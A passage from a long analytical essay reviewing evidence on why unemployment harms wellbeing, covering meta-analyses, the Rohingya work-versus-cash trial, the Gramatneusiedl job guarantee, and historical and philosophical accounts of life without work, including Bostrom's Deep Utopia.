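The result for status also depends heavily on which of two common questionnaires researchers use. Studies using one found a correlation of 0.44 between status and mental health, while those using the other found 0.17. Paul and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that one of the questionnaires may not measure what it should. Until researchers explain the difference, these figures are a weak basis for ranking recognition above or below purpose.

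Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, tested Jahoda's and Fryer's accounts together, using 90 sources, 1,147 effect sizes and data on 69,723 people. They found that employed people had more of all six benefits, and that people with more of each benefit had less distress and greater life satisfaction. Money was linked especially strongly to life satisfaction. The researchers concluded that the two accounts should be used together.

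They also asked which benefits could explain why unemployed people do worse. Money and all the latent functions except activity fully explained the difference in distress. Only purpose, status and money helped explain the difference in life satisfaction, and they explained only part of it. So a lack of structure may make people anxious or low without making them less satisfied with their lives, and a study that measures only life satisfaction could easily miss this effect.

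### Whether only a job will do

If Jahoda was right that employment is the main source of the latent functions, everyone without a job should be short of them, including people who don't want one. Paul and colleagues compared employed people with students, homemakers and retired people. Across the five functions together, students were worse off than employed people by only 0.18 of a standard deviation, and homemakers did not differ clearly from employed people. Retired people were worse off by 0.70 of a standard deviation, about as much as unemployed people.

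Paul and colleagues defend Jahoda's theory by arguing that students and homemakers are close to the world of work. A university has timetables and deadlines, and many modern homemakers are on parental leave from a job. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because homemakers doing badly would have supported it and their doing well is attributed to employment anyway. A simpler reading is that a household or a course of study can meet much the same needs as a job. Few studies covered these groups, however, and most of the evidence comes from Australia, North America and western Europe.

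Jahoda's list may also be incomplete, and Paul and colleagues suggest adding competence to it. Paul and a colleague, Andrea Zechmann, surveyed the same unemployed people six times and found that they felt more competent when they got new jobs, which affected their mental health. This supports self-determination theory, which treats structure as useful largely because it helps people feel competent.

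### Cause and effect

Most of these figures come from asking people about their mental health and their lives at the same time. Low mood may affect their answers, as with Gallup's question about respect, and depression can also make it hard to keep regular hours.

Selenko, Batinic and Paul (2011), in *Does latent deprivation lead to psychological distress?*, questioned people four times, starting with 1,026 participants, some with jobs and some without. Those who lacked the latent functions tended to have worse psychological health six months later. This makes it less likely that poor health explains the whole link, though something else, such as a failing marriage, could still have caused first the isolation and then the distress.

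Unhappiness can also cause unemployment. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies that followed people in rich countries. Unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 of a standard deviation lower than that of employed people. In the few studies that measured changes, wellbeing fell by about 0.25 of a standard deviation when people became unemployed. Low wellbeing also predicted later unemployment, slightly more strongly than unemployment predicted later low wellbeing. Depressed people may lose their jobs more often, or struggle in interviews.

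Among people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two, the gap in wellbeing was 0.76. Long unemployment may well reduce wellbeing, but happier people may also find work sooner, so that those still unemployed are the less happy ones.

The Marienthal study avoids this problem because the workers lost their jobs when the factory closed, not because of their moods. The old study and the modern ones support each other. There is good evidence that losing a job harms people, and reasonable evidence that part of the harm comes from losing structure, purpose and status. It is much less certain how much harm each loss causes, because people usually lose all three together.

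### When other people expect you to work

Being out of work may hurt mainly because other people think you should be working. If so, it should hurt more where that expectation is stronger.

Gedikli and colleagues tested whether the wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people is larger in countries where people believe more strongly that everyone should work, using an index of that belief. The gap was nearly the same in both groups of countries: unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.22 of a standard deviation lower where the norm was strong and 0.20 lower where it was weak. When the researchers left out one very large study, the gap in the countries with strong norms rose to 1.25, which they took as support for the idea. But a result that changes this much when one study is removed is unreliable. The researchers also found no clear pattern when they used each country's exact score instead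 of dividing the countries into two groups.

They found a clearer difference between the sexes, as unemployment went with a loss of 0.72 for men and 0.48 for women. This fits the explanation from norms, because many people still expect men in particular to earn a living. It also fits the finding from Marienthal that women without wages still had plenty to do.

Comparisons within countries are more convincing. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in places and periods with more unemployment. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) lists similar findings from Australia, South Africa and Germany. This pattern makes sense if people feel less ashamed of being unemployed when many others are in the same position. A lack of money or a timetable would not easily explain it, because other people's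 unemployment doesn't provide an unemployed person with either.

Company is another possible explanation besides shame, since an unemployed man whose friends are also out of work has people to spend the day with. But Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured attitudes more directly, using regional votes on cutting unemployment benefits. Where fewer people supported the cuts, which suggests a weaker work ethic, unemployed people's wellbeing was closer to that of their employed neighbours.

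Unemployment affected about three in four families in Marienthal, and many people still despaired. Having neighbours who are also out of work evidently does not protect people from despair when they are going hungry.

### Retiring from unemployment

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found a way to separate a person's social standing from the rest of their life. When a long-term unemployed man retires, he still has no job, but people no longer expect him to work because he is a pensioner.

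Researchers used a German survey that questioned the same people every year from 1984 to 2009, and selected those who retired at 50 or older and did not intend to work again. Of these, 696 had been unemployed for at least two years and about 2,100 had been working. Each year, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Those who retired from a job stayed at 7.2 on average. Those who retired from long-term unemployment rose from 6.1 to 6.5 and stayed at about that level in the following years.

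The rise remained after the researchers allowed for changes in health and income, so these don't fully explain it. Nor was it limited to contented people who chose to retire. German rules required many unemployed people on benefits to take their pension as soon as they qualified, and Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) reported an even larger rise when retirement was forced in this way. The rise was also larger for men. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the researchers' own summary, puts the rise in satisfaction at about 0.3 points for a typical man with a partner, compared with about 0.2 for getting married.

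An earlier study by Knabe and others makes the result less surprising. They found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over an ordinary day as employed people did. They were sadder than employed people doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Yet they were much less satisfied with their lives. People can enjoy their days and still think their lives are going badly, and unemployed people in Germany tended to think better of their lives once they could call themselves retired.

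Hetschko and colleagues conclude that failing to meet the norm of working is *solely* responsible for the lasting loss of wellbeing, and that a lack of structure and social contact matters little in the long run. They reason that satisfaction recovers completely when people retire, even though retirement restores neither. This conclusion is too strong, for several reasons.

The researchers assumed that people's daily routines stayed the same, without measuring them. But at least one thing does change, because retired people can stop looking for work. According to VoxEU, men who had been job-hunting gained nearly 0.7 points, more than twice as much as other men. Some of that gain may be relief at no longer getting rejection letters. A pension is also more secure than a benefit that officials can review, and the researchers allowed for the size of people's incomes but not their security. Wolff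 and de-Shalit's work with immigrants suggests that such security matters a great deal.

Life satisfaction is also the measure least likely to reflect the effects of structure. Aitken and colleagues found that structure helped explain unemployed people's distress but not their lower life satisfaction. A newly retired man might rate his life more highly than he did before and still sleep badly because he has no reason to get up.

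Even so, the study is evidence against the view that people need a job. It fits with Paul and colleagues' finding that retired people had much less social contact and activity than workers, by about one standard deviation each, but were only 0.16 standard deviations lower on status. Unemployed people were 0.94 lower. Retirement seems to make people's days quieter without lowering their status much, and those who retired from a job were on average as satisfied as before.

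Retiring also did not make anyone more useful to others. If their daily lives stayed much the same, the improvement came from a change in what counted as an acceptable way to live at their age, not from a new purpose. German society had therefore created the need for a job, or this part of it, and that need ended on a date set by pension law. The underlying need for a respectable place among other people may be much more general, and being a pensioner was another way to meet it.

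Recognition may also have had little to do with it. People who retire usually stop wanting a job, and so stop failing by their own standards. The researchers included only people who had accepted retirement in this way, and VoxEU warns that forcing retirement on others might not help them. Separating the two explanations would require people who no longer wanted work but whose neighbours still looked down on them for not working. If they were as satisfied as pensioners, their own standards would have been the problem, and other people's opinions would matter less than Jahoda thought.

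How anyone could help a man of forty who has lost his job depends on why he is suffering. If he feels he has failed by his own standards, a conversation with a friend or an AI assistant might help him revise them. If he is suffering because his neighbours think less of him, an assistant could encourage him to think of himself as retired, but his neighbours would still expect him to find work.

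## Experiments that separate work from money

People usually lose their job and their pay together, but an experiment can separate the two by giving some people money and paying others the same amount to do a job. If the workers end up better off, the money can't explain the difference.

### A job in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Roughly 780,000 Rohingya fled there from ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017, and they cannot legally hold formal jobs. Many spend much of the day napping or sitting idle, and in interviews they often asked for something to do with their hands.

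The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous fortnight. They assigned blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- The control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering the same survey.
- The employment group received 150 taka a day for a job that took about three days a week, which also came to 450 taka.

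For people living on rations this was a lot of money, enough to at least double what they could consume.

Workers walked round their block four times a day with a sheet of pictures and tallied what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as cooking, praying or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations needed the information to plan services. Staff checked the sheets every week for copying and mistakes, and could withhold a week's pay after three bad weeks in a row.

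Hussam and colleagues found that the employment group had better wellbeing than the cash group, even though the cash group got the same money and kept their time. Economists usually treat work as something people put up with for the pay, which would predict the reverse. On an index of seven wellbeing measures, the employment group finished 0.21 standard deviations above the control group, while the cash group finished only 0.06 above it, a gap small enough to be chance. The table shows the index and its parts in standard deviations. Higher figures are better, so a positive figure for depression means less of it.

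| Measure | Work compared with control | Cash compared with control | Work clearly better than cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.21 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | No |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | Yes |

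Cash improved life satisfaction nearly as much as work did, which fits the finding by Aitken and colleagues that money is especially closely linked to life satisfaction. A survey that measured only life satisfaction would therefore have shown little advantage of work over cash.

Depression fell by more than the 0.15 standard deviations that other researchers found after a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers. But the questionnaire's threshold for depression includes even mild symptoms, and 84% of the control group met that threshold at the end. Work reduced the proportion by ten percentage points, so about three in four workers were still depressed. A part-time job could hardly make up for the loss of their homes and, in many cases, their relatives.

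The workers probably didn't say they felt better just to please whoever gave them the job, because the cash group had as much reason to be grateful, and the workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which are hard to fake. Six weeks after the job ended, the workers still reported less stress than the control group, but they were no longer clearly more satisfied with life.

### Working for nothing

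At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. They then drew a wage at random and gave the work to anyone whose minimum was no higher, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum. Some of those willing to work for nothing could choose to answer a brief survey for a fee instead.

About 70% of the workers were willing to work the extra week unpaid. About 55% were willing even if they had to give up 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings when the trial began. In the abstract, Hussam and colleagues give a single figure of 66% for those willing to keep working temporarily for free.

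Although they were very poor, some people gave up money to count their neighbours. Some of them may have hoped to impress a future employer, since aid organisations provide most of the jobs in the camps. The researchers told them that there would be no more work. They had also given half the participants, chosen at random, a certificate to show to employers, and it made no difference to the workers' wellbeing. So better job prospects probably don't explain why the workers felt better, but they might still explain why some worked for nothing.

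### Men and women

In the abstract of a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues wrote that the benefits of work were concentrated among men. They were more cautious in the 2022 version. Men who worked finished 0.23 units above the control group on the index, compared with only 0.05 for men who received cash. For women, the figures were 0.17 and 0.09, and the difference between work and cash could easily be due to chance. But only 223 women completed the final survey, compared with 503 men, and the gain from work did not differ clearly between the sexes. All the women also needed their husbands' permission to take part, so they may not be typical.

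The researchers asked people to score their own value to their family on a scale where its most valuable member was a 10. Men's scores went up if they had a job and down if they received only cash, although the fall could be due to chance. Women's scores went up slightly either way. Rohingya men are traditionally the breadwinners, so a man may feel that a handout shows he has failed in that role, while a woman may see it as something extra that she brings home. If this is the explanation, men benefited from the job partly because their society expects them to earn.

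### What it was about the job

Hussam and colleagues tried to find out which features of the job helped, but they stress that they could not settle the question. The clearest difference was that people who worked ranked themselves higher within their families than people who received cash. They also ranked themselves higher in their community, but this difference largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for family rank.

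The question about how valuable people think they are measures a mixture of purpose and recognition, so the result doesn't show that recognition caused the effect. A man may rank himself higher because his wife has begun to ask his opinion, or because he feels useful even though she thinks the job is silly. The wives were not asked for their views, so the answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

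The evidence on structure is weaker than it looks. The researchers gave randomly chosen workers a calendar marking all their working days for the two months, and told the others their schedule one week at a time. The calendar had no effect on how stable people felt. But everyone had the same sort of job and knew their hours at least a week ahead, so the experiment tested only the effect of longer notice. Someone whose week has no fixed points might still benefit from having some.

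Boredom doesn't seem to explain the results either. People who had spent more of their day idle before the trial gained no more from the job than others, and the workers reported about as many idle hours as the cash group. Doing the work seemed to matter, beyond being able to say they had a job, because workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day.

The researchers point out that the tallying was simple enough for the refugees to have organized something similar themselves. They hadn't, perhaps because it would have seemed pointless without somebody who wanted the results. If the aid organisations had thrown the sheets away, the job would have been a pseudo-satisfier of the need to be useful, but the workers would presumably have felt just as useful, at least until they found out, and the index would still have risen.

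### Guaranteed jobs in Gramatneusiedl

Marienthal, the village that Jahoda and her colleagues studied in the 1930s, is now part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job there to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

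Participants spent about eight weeks in training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage, and staff adapted them to people's health and interests. People on benefits had to do the training, but the jobs were voluntary, and everyone who was offered one accepted.

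Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons. In the first, an experiment, they paired the first 62 participants with others similar in age, sex, education, health and time out of work, and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group were due to have been in work for about two months and the late group had just begun training. They also compared the participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Finally, they compared the whole municipality with a weighted average of similar towns to check whether the new jobs had put other people out of work, and found no sign of this.

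The table gives some results from the experiment, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The last column shows how often a gain at least this large would come up by chance if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Early group | Late group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2.9% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
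| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 5.7% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12.3% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17.3% |

Kasy and Lehner's results are uneven, although their introduction says the results support Jahoda's account of all five latent functions. Recognition improved fairly clearly, but the gains in purpose and time structure were small enough to be due to chance. Symptoms of depression and anxiety did not clearly improve either. Only 43 people answered these questions, too few to rule out moderate effects. The researchers also compared the two groups on about thirty outcomes, and one or two would probably pass a 3% significance test by chance.

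The early group had been employed for only about half the days since the programme began. If the programme worked entirely through employment, the effect of having a job would be roughly double the differences in the table. Training may also have given the late group some structure already, but it can't have changed much, because their combined score for the benefits of work was hardly higher than that of unemployed people in the other towns.

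People's ratings of their own social status followed a different pattern from recognition. The early and late groups gave almost the same ratings, about 0.6, while unemployed people in the other towns averaged 0.5. The late group seem to have felt better about their standing once they knew a job was coming. This resembles the German finding that long-term unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire, although their days may hardly change. But only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusual.

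Most of the gains lasted. In February 2022, when both groups had been in the programme for at least ten months, participants still had higher scores for status and for the benefits of work than unemployed people in the other towns.

Unlike the Rohingya trial, this one does not separate work from money. The early group's average income was about €390 a month higher than the late group's, and money worries can harm people's sleep and mood whether or not they have a job. Until the end of 2022, the programme cost about €390 a month more per participant than the state would otherwise have spent. It would be useful to know how people would have fared if the employment service had given them that money without the work.

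### A thousand dollars a month

The American non-profit OpenResearch tested the effects of giving people money that did not come from a job. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, report that OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress considerably, but only for a short time. Karoub (2024), in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs*, reports that the improvement lasted about a year and that people reported no improvement in physical health.

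The payments had a modest effect on work. According to a summary by UChicago Urban Labs, employment rose in both groups during the trial, but in the second and third years it was two percentage points lower among people who received the larger payments. Those with jobs worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, which gave them a little more free time but hardly enough to change how they lived.

OpenResearch suggests several reasons why the improvement in mental health faded. Food prices rose and the government withdrew its extra pandemic aid, although these changes affected both groups. Relief in the first year may also have made recipients more aware of stress later. Or they may have got used to the money, as people often do.

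Comparing this with the Rohingya trial doesn't show that the benefits of work last longer than those of money. The refugees had their jobs for only eight weeks, and the Americans were also doing better after eight weeks than after three years. A job counting neighbours might well stop helping by the second year. The results from Gramatneusiedl suggest that a better job can help for longer, but the workers there also kept receiving more money.

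The American trial also doesn't show how people fare without work, because most people who would otherwise have had a job still had one. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people who stopped working altogether but had a secure income.

### Jobs as bundles

The trials differ in what they can isolate:

| Comparison | Difference in work | Difference in money |
|---|---|---|
| Rohingya trial, employment and cash groups | A part-time job | None |
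| Rohingya trial, cash and control groups | None | 400 taka a week |
| Gramatneusiedl, early and late groups | A job, for most of the early group | About €390 a month |
| OpenResearch, larger and smaller payments | Slightly less work | $950 a month |

Only the comparison between the Rohingya employment and cash groups varies work while keeping money the same. It is good evidence that a job can help people for reasons other than pay. But the job also gave refugees a reason to go outside, a task they could improve at, an employer who checked their work and something to tell their families about. Any one of these, or several together, might have produced the benefit.

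Researchers could test the parts of the bundle separately by varying one at a time. They could let some workers choose their hours and give others fixed ones, or show only some workers what an aid organisation had done with their tallies. They could thank some workers in front of their neighbours and others in private. The calendar was a first attempt at this, but it changed very little about the job.

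None of the trials tested whether something other than a job would do as well. Suppose a fourth group of refugees had received the cash and a place in a football league, with matches three days a week and team-mates who relied on them. If they had done as well as the workers, that would have been evidence that sport can meet the same need. The actual trial showed only that the workers did better than people who were offered nothing to do, which is a low standard of comparison. Hussam and colleagues chose it to measure what a job does for people beyond the pay, and it was the right choice for that purpose.

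We can also learn little from the trials about people who don't want to work. To join the Rohingya trial, people had to be willing to work for two months, so anyone who was content without work and turned it down would have been left out. In Gramatneusiedl, the participants had been unemployed for a long time in a country where people expect adults to have jobs. Their gains in recognition may have come partly from no longer facing disapproval, which people whose neighbours respect a life of leisure wouldn't face anyway.

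## Societies without paid work, past and imagined

The refugees in Bangladesh and the villagers in Austria lived among people who expected adults, or at least men, to earn a living. For most of history, few people had a job in the modern sense, and some looked down on anyone who did. If purpose, structure and recognition are lasting needs, people without jobs must have met them in other ways or suffered without them.

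Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has used hunter-gatherers to argue that people can find life worthwhile without the work they are used to. An essay in Life & Letters (2026) quotes him suggesting that hunter-gatherers might have thought life "meaningless without hunting" and our well-fed society "devoid of purpose". He is guessing what they would say, but anthropologists have lived with hunter-gatherers and recorded how they spend their days.

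### Work and rest in the Kalahari

In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee was living with the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers in the northern Kalahari, in what is now Botswana. For four weeks he recorded who went out for food each day, and found that adults did so on about two and a half days a week. He later added the time they spent on housework and making tools, which brought the total to a little over forty hours a week. The Ju/'hoansi did this work without an employer to set their hours. A woman could gather enough in a day to feed her family for three. A man might hunt hard for a week and then not at all for two or three weeks.

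Healthy young people contributed very little. The Ju/'hoansi did not expect them to provide food regularly until they married, which men often did in their early twenties. Lee saw teenagers visiting one camp after another while their older relatives fed them. This is weak evidence against the idea that everyone who can work has to be useful to be well, because Lee did not measure how these young people felt, and they could look forward to becoming providers later.

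The Ju/'hoansi also tried to stop good hunters from enjoying their success. Lee once bought a very large ox for a Christmas feast, and for days people told him it was a bag of bones. A man eventually explained that they talked this way about every big kill to keep the hunter gentle, because a young man who brings home a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants.

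The Ju/'hoansi custom of insulting a hunter's meat suggests that hunters wanted admiration, since people would otherwise hardly need the custom. Yet the Ju/'hoansi lived together with very little open praise. Everyone got a share of the meat, which is a kind of respect. This fits the view that people need respect more than esteem, though the best hunters presumably knew they were the best.

Edwin Wilmsen and other critics have argued that the Ju/'hoansi traded with cattle herders, and sometimes worked for them, long before Lee arrived. If so, the Ju/'hoansi are a poor guide to the Stone Age, but they are still an example of people who lived mostly without wages or bosses.

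### Whether people need the clock

In his 1967 essay *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism*, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that the regular working day is quite recent. Before factories, he thought, most people worked by the task, milking cows when they needed milking and fishing when the tide was right. In Madagascar, people might measure half an hour by how long rice takes to cook, and a moment by the time needed to fry a locust.

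English weavers and other craftsmen who controlled their own work often took Monday off, a custom they called Saint Monday. They worked slowly on Tuesday and then rushed to finish by the end of the week. Employers who paid by the hour had good reason to dislike this, and they brought in bells, clocks and fines, while schools and preachers taught punctuality. E. P. Thompson thought the change took three generations. Workers learned from their masters that time mattered, their children campaigned for a ten-hour day, and their grandchildren went on strike for overtime pay.

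If he was right, industrial society had created the difficulty that Jahoda's unemployed people had in arranging their own time.

Later historians have found clock discipline where E. P. Thompson's theory would not lead us to expect it. Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift showed that English people used clock time in ordinary life long before they worked in factories. Medieval cloth towns rang bells to begin and end the working day. Mark Smith found that slaveholders in the American South ran their plantations by the watch, although they paid no wages. Thomas Smith described Japanese peasants who planned their farm work carefully before Japan industrialised.

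But E. P. Thompson was probably right that many people's weeks became fuller and more regular. Hans-Joachim Voth studied witness testimony from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of a crime, and Voth found that far more of them were at work on Mondays by 1800 than fifty years earlier.

The weavers' week also had a pattern, since they regularly took Monday off, a custom known as Saint Monday. People used to a different pattern can easily mistake this kind of order for a lack of order. The Hedgehog Review's *Toward a Leisure Ethic* (2023) quotes the American ethnologist William Churchill, who thought Pacific islanders would cancel any engagement for sport. But islanders who regularly gathered for sport must have had some way of arranging it.

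People have lived without fixed hours in many places, so fixed hours are at most one way to meet the need for structure. Societies with no predictable order in their days are much harder to find. That may be because people need such order, or only because the sun, the seasons and other people's habits supply it regardless. Historians can't easily tell these explanations apart. We also don't know whether the weavers would have been healthier with steadier hours, because nobody studied this at the time.

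### Courtiers, hostesses and neighbours

Unlike weavers and foragers, courtiers did not have to work to eat. In her Asterisk magazine essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier uses courtiers to imagine what people will do all day if AI takes over all economically necessary work. She agrees with the many people who expect relationships to fill the gap, but she finds the prospect unattractive.

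Collier's main example is the duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote enormous memoirs of the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. He devoted much of his life to disputes about rank, such as whether certain magistrates could wear their ceremonial hats in the presence of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and to look for signs of alliances in their clothes. She finds much the same life in the memoirs of Catherine the Great of Russia, a far more intelligent observer than Saint-Simon.

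Louis XIV's courtiers had plenty of structure. Saint-Simon wrote that anyone with an almanac and a watch could tell from hundreds of miles away what the king was doing. The courtiers also had purpose. Saint-Simon took the etiquette of hats seriously, though an outsider may think it ridiculous.

Historians give a more varied picture of the French nobility than the memoirs Collier draws on. She relies on Antoine Lilti, who argued against Dena Goodman that the famous salons were mostly places of aristocratic entertainment and gossip. Goodman thought the women who ran the salons had made them places for serious intellectual work. Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret found nobles investing in mines and ironworks. Jay Smith showed that nobles had long thought of themselves as earning the king's notice by serving him, often in war. Saint-Simon himself had been a soldier, sat on the council that governed France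 after Louis XIV died, and went to Spain as ambassador. Collier acknowledges that some aristocrats had real duties, but those duties weaken the comparison with a world in which nobody has any.

A closer match is a group of rich women in a Midwestern American city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander described in *Women of the Upper Class* (1984). Only one had a job. The others hosted dinners, made sure their children married suitable people, and sat on the boards of operas and hospitals and raised money for them. About a third disliked the volunteering but felt obliged to do it. They didn't much mind whether it achieved anything, and one said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

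This sounds like a pseudo-satisfier, since the women felt useful without being sure that they were. But on the whole they enjoyed their lives, and Collier reports no sign of the harm that an unmet need should cause. Perhaps they did not need to be useful. The boards gave them regular company and confirmed their place in the city's upper class, which may have been what they needed. That would also explain why they did not want the staff or the people they were helping to have much influence over the charities.

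Collier's last group, the Italian Americans of Boston's West End, had jobs but took little interest in them. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958. They worked as much as they had to and spent their evenings in one another's kitchens with siblings, cousins and childhood friends. A man's talent for conversation won him far more admiration than anything he did at work. Life there was warm but very conformist, and boys might bully another boy for doing too well at school. People who wanted a career and a house in the suburbs had mostly left, so Gans met the people this life suited.

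Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work, self-realisation or service to a greater purpose, but that they need the respect of their peers and a social framework that defines who they are. Her cases only partly support this. They show that people can do without grand purposes, but everyone in them has aims of some kind. People in all these groups worked hard to get respect, which is good evidence that the desire for it lasts. To show that they needed it, we would have to know what happened to those who failed to get it. Saint-Simon, for example, lived to be eighty despite feeling slighted nearly all the time.

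### From honour to dignity

A duke like Saint-Simon had less honour if magistrates could keep their hats on in front of dukes. In the same essay where he calls recognition a vital need, Charles Taylor says that this kind of honour depends on some people not having it. He compares it to the Order of Canada, a national award that would be worthless if every adult Canadian received one.

Taylor thinks that as the old hierarchies collapsed, honour was replaced by the idea of dignity, which everyone has equally. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks instead that the idea of rank survived, but societies raised everyone to a high rank, so that an ordinary citizen can now expect some of the treatment once reserved for a nobleman. On either account, recognition became something that everyone in a society could have.

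Commoners, like nobles, always cared about their good name. Around 1600, London women of modest means regularly took neighbours to the church courts for calling them whores. So the concern for recognition seems to have lasted through the change from honour to dignity, while people changed their minds about who could claim recognition and on what grounds.

Collier also contrasts honour with dignity, but she means a dignity that people earn by being diligent and productive. She likes this kind of dignity because almost any job can provide it. She cites an analysis of life stories that the American government collected from elderly people in the late 1930s, in which work featured as prominently as family and community. Few of them had followed a vocation, but they valued the skills they had learned, a job well done and the recognition of bosses and workmates. In Studs Terkel's interviews with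 workers in Chicago in the early 1970s, people complained that employers treated them like robots, and they minded the disrespect more than the repetition.

If machines did all the work, people would still have dignity in Taylor's sense, because nobody has to do anything to have it, but they would lose the main way of earning it in Collier's sense. She fears that people would then fall back on family and clan, which are harder for outsiders to join. Her worry is reasonable, but a society that gives dignity to people who work also withholds it from people who can't. That rule had counted against the long-term unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they retired, and some people like them might welcome its end.

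### When machines do everything

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which people have built superintelligent AI safely and share its benefits well, and asks what would be left for them to do.

Bostrom distinguishes two problems, which Matthew Hammerton explains in a 2024 review also called *Deep Utopia*. In the first, "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs, but people still have to learn, exercise and bring up their children. Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could deal with this by teaching people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. On a New York Times podcast, he pointed out that children and healthy, well-off retired people often live well without working. The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* objects that they can do so only because other people work to support them. This is true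 today, but it would not be if machines did the work.

People who cannot work are often miserable, even when they have enough to live on. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, quoted in Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter*, cites them in arguing that a society with no practical need to work "would be hell". But their misery is weak evidence about a society in which nobody works, because many of them are ill or in pain and nearly all of them live among people who can work.

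Bostrom's second problem, "deep redundancy", is harder. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a purpose, in a demanding sense, means pursuing something worthwhile that takes sustained effort and draws on one's abilities.
2. With sufficiently advanced technology, a machine could achieve almost any result more easily than a person could.
3. This includes results in the person's own life. Tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept, and editing her brain could teach her Greek.
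4. Her effort would therefore be unnecessary for almost anything she wanted to achieve, and it seems that she would have no purpose in this sense.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their lives a shape. He asks whether their lives would keep that shape if the demands disappeared. The worry concerns structure as much as purpose, though an AI could presumably provide some structure on request, such as by waking people at seven.

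Bostrom's main answer is what he calls artificial purpose. Golfers want to get a ball into eighteen holes, but only by hitting it with a club. Carrying the ball to each hole by hand would not count, because the restriction is part of the goal. People in Bostrom's utopia could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine, which would make their own effort necessary.

This works well for games. Computers have played better chess than any human for many years, and people still enjoy chess. John Danaher also thinks, in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), that a life of play could be good and that the loss of jobs need not make life meaningless. But some activities lose their purpose when they are turned into games. A researcher looking for a cancer drug wants patients to recover. If a machine has already found the drug, she can carry on without looking at the answer,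 but her search will no longer help patients and will be more like solving a crossword. *All Play and No Work?* raises this problem for science, philosophy and art, where AI could make human efforts seem pointless even though people value the work for its own sake.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* describes achievement as using our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. We can make artificial purposes as difficult as we like, so whether fulfilling them is an achievement depends on whether the end is worthwhile. The philosopher Bernard Suits, who defended a life of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), recognized this problem. He imagined people in utopia who want to build houses and make discoveries even though nobody needs them to, and he feared that some would find their lives worthless if they learned they had only been playing.

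Some purposes might survive because people want a particular person rather than a result. A girl who wants her father at the school play will not be satisfied with a machine in his place, even if it is a better audience. Bostrom accepts that AI might become better company than people, which would make friends less useful to one another. The girl would still want her father there, because his usefulness was not her reason for inviting him.

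Bostrom also argues that people could lead meaningful lives even if nobody needed their efforts. According to Hammerton, he considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. People in utopia could do that better than we can, and they could also have intense pleasures and experiences of great beauty. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such goods against a loss of meaning, so we cannot tell whether they would make up for it. A thought experiment is unlikely to settle whether other goods can substitute for purpose.

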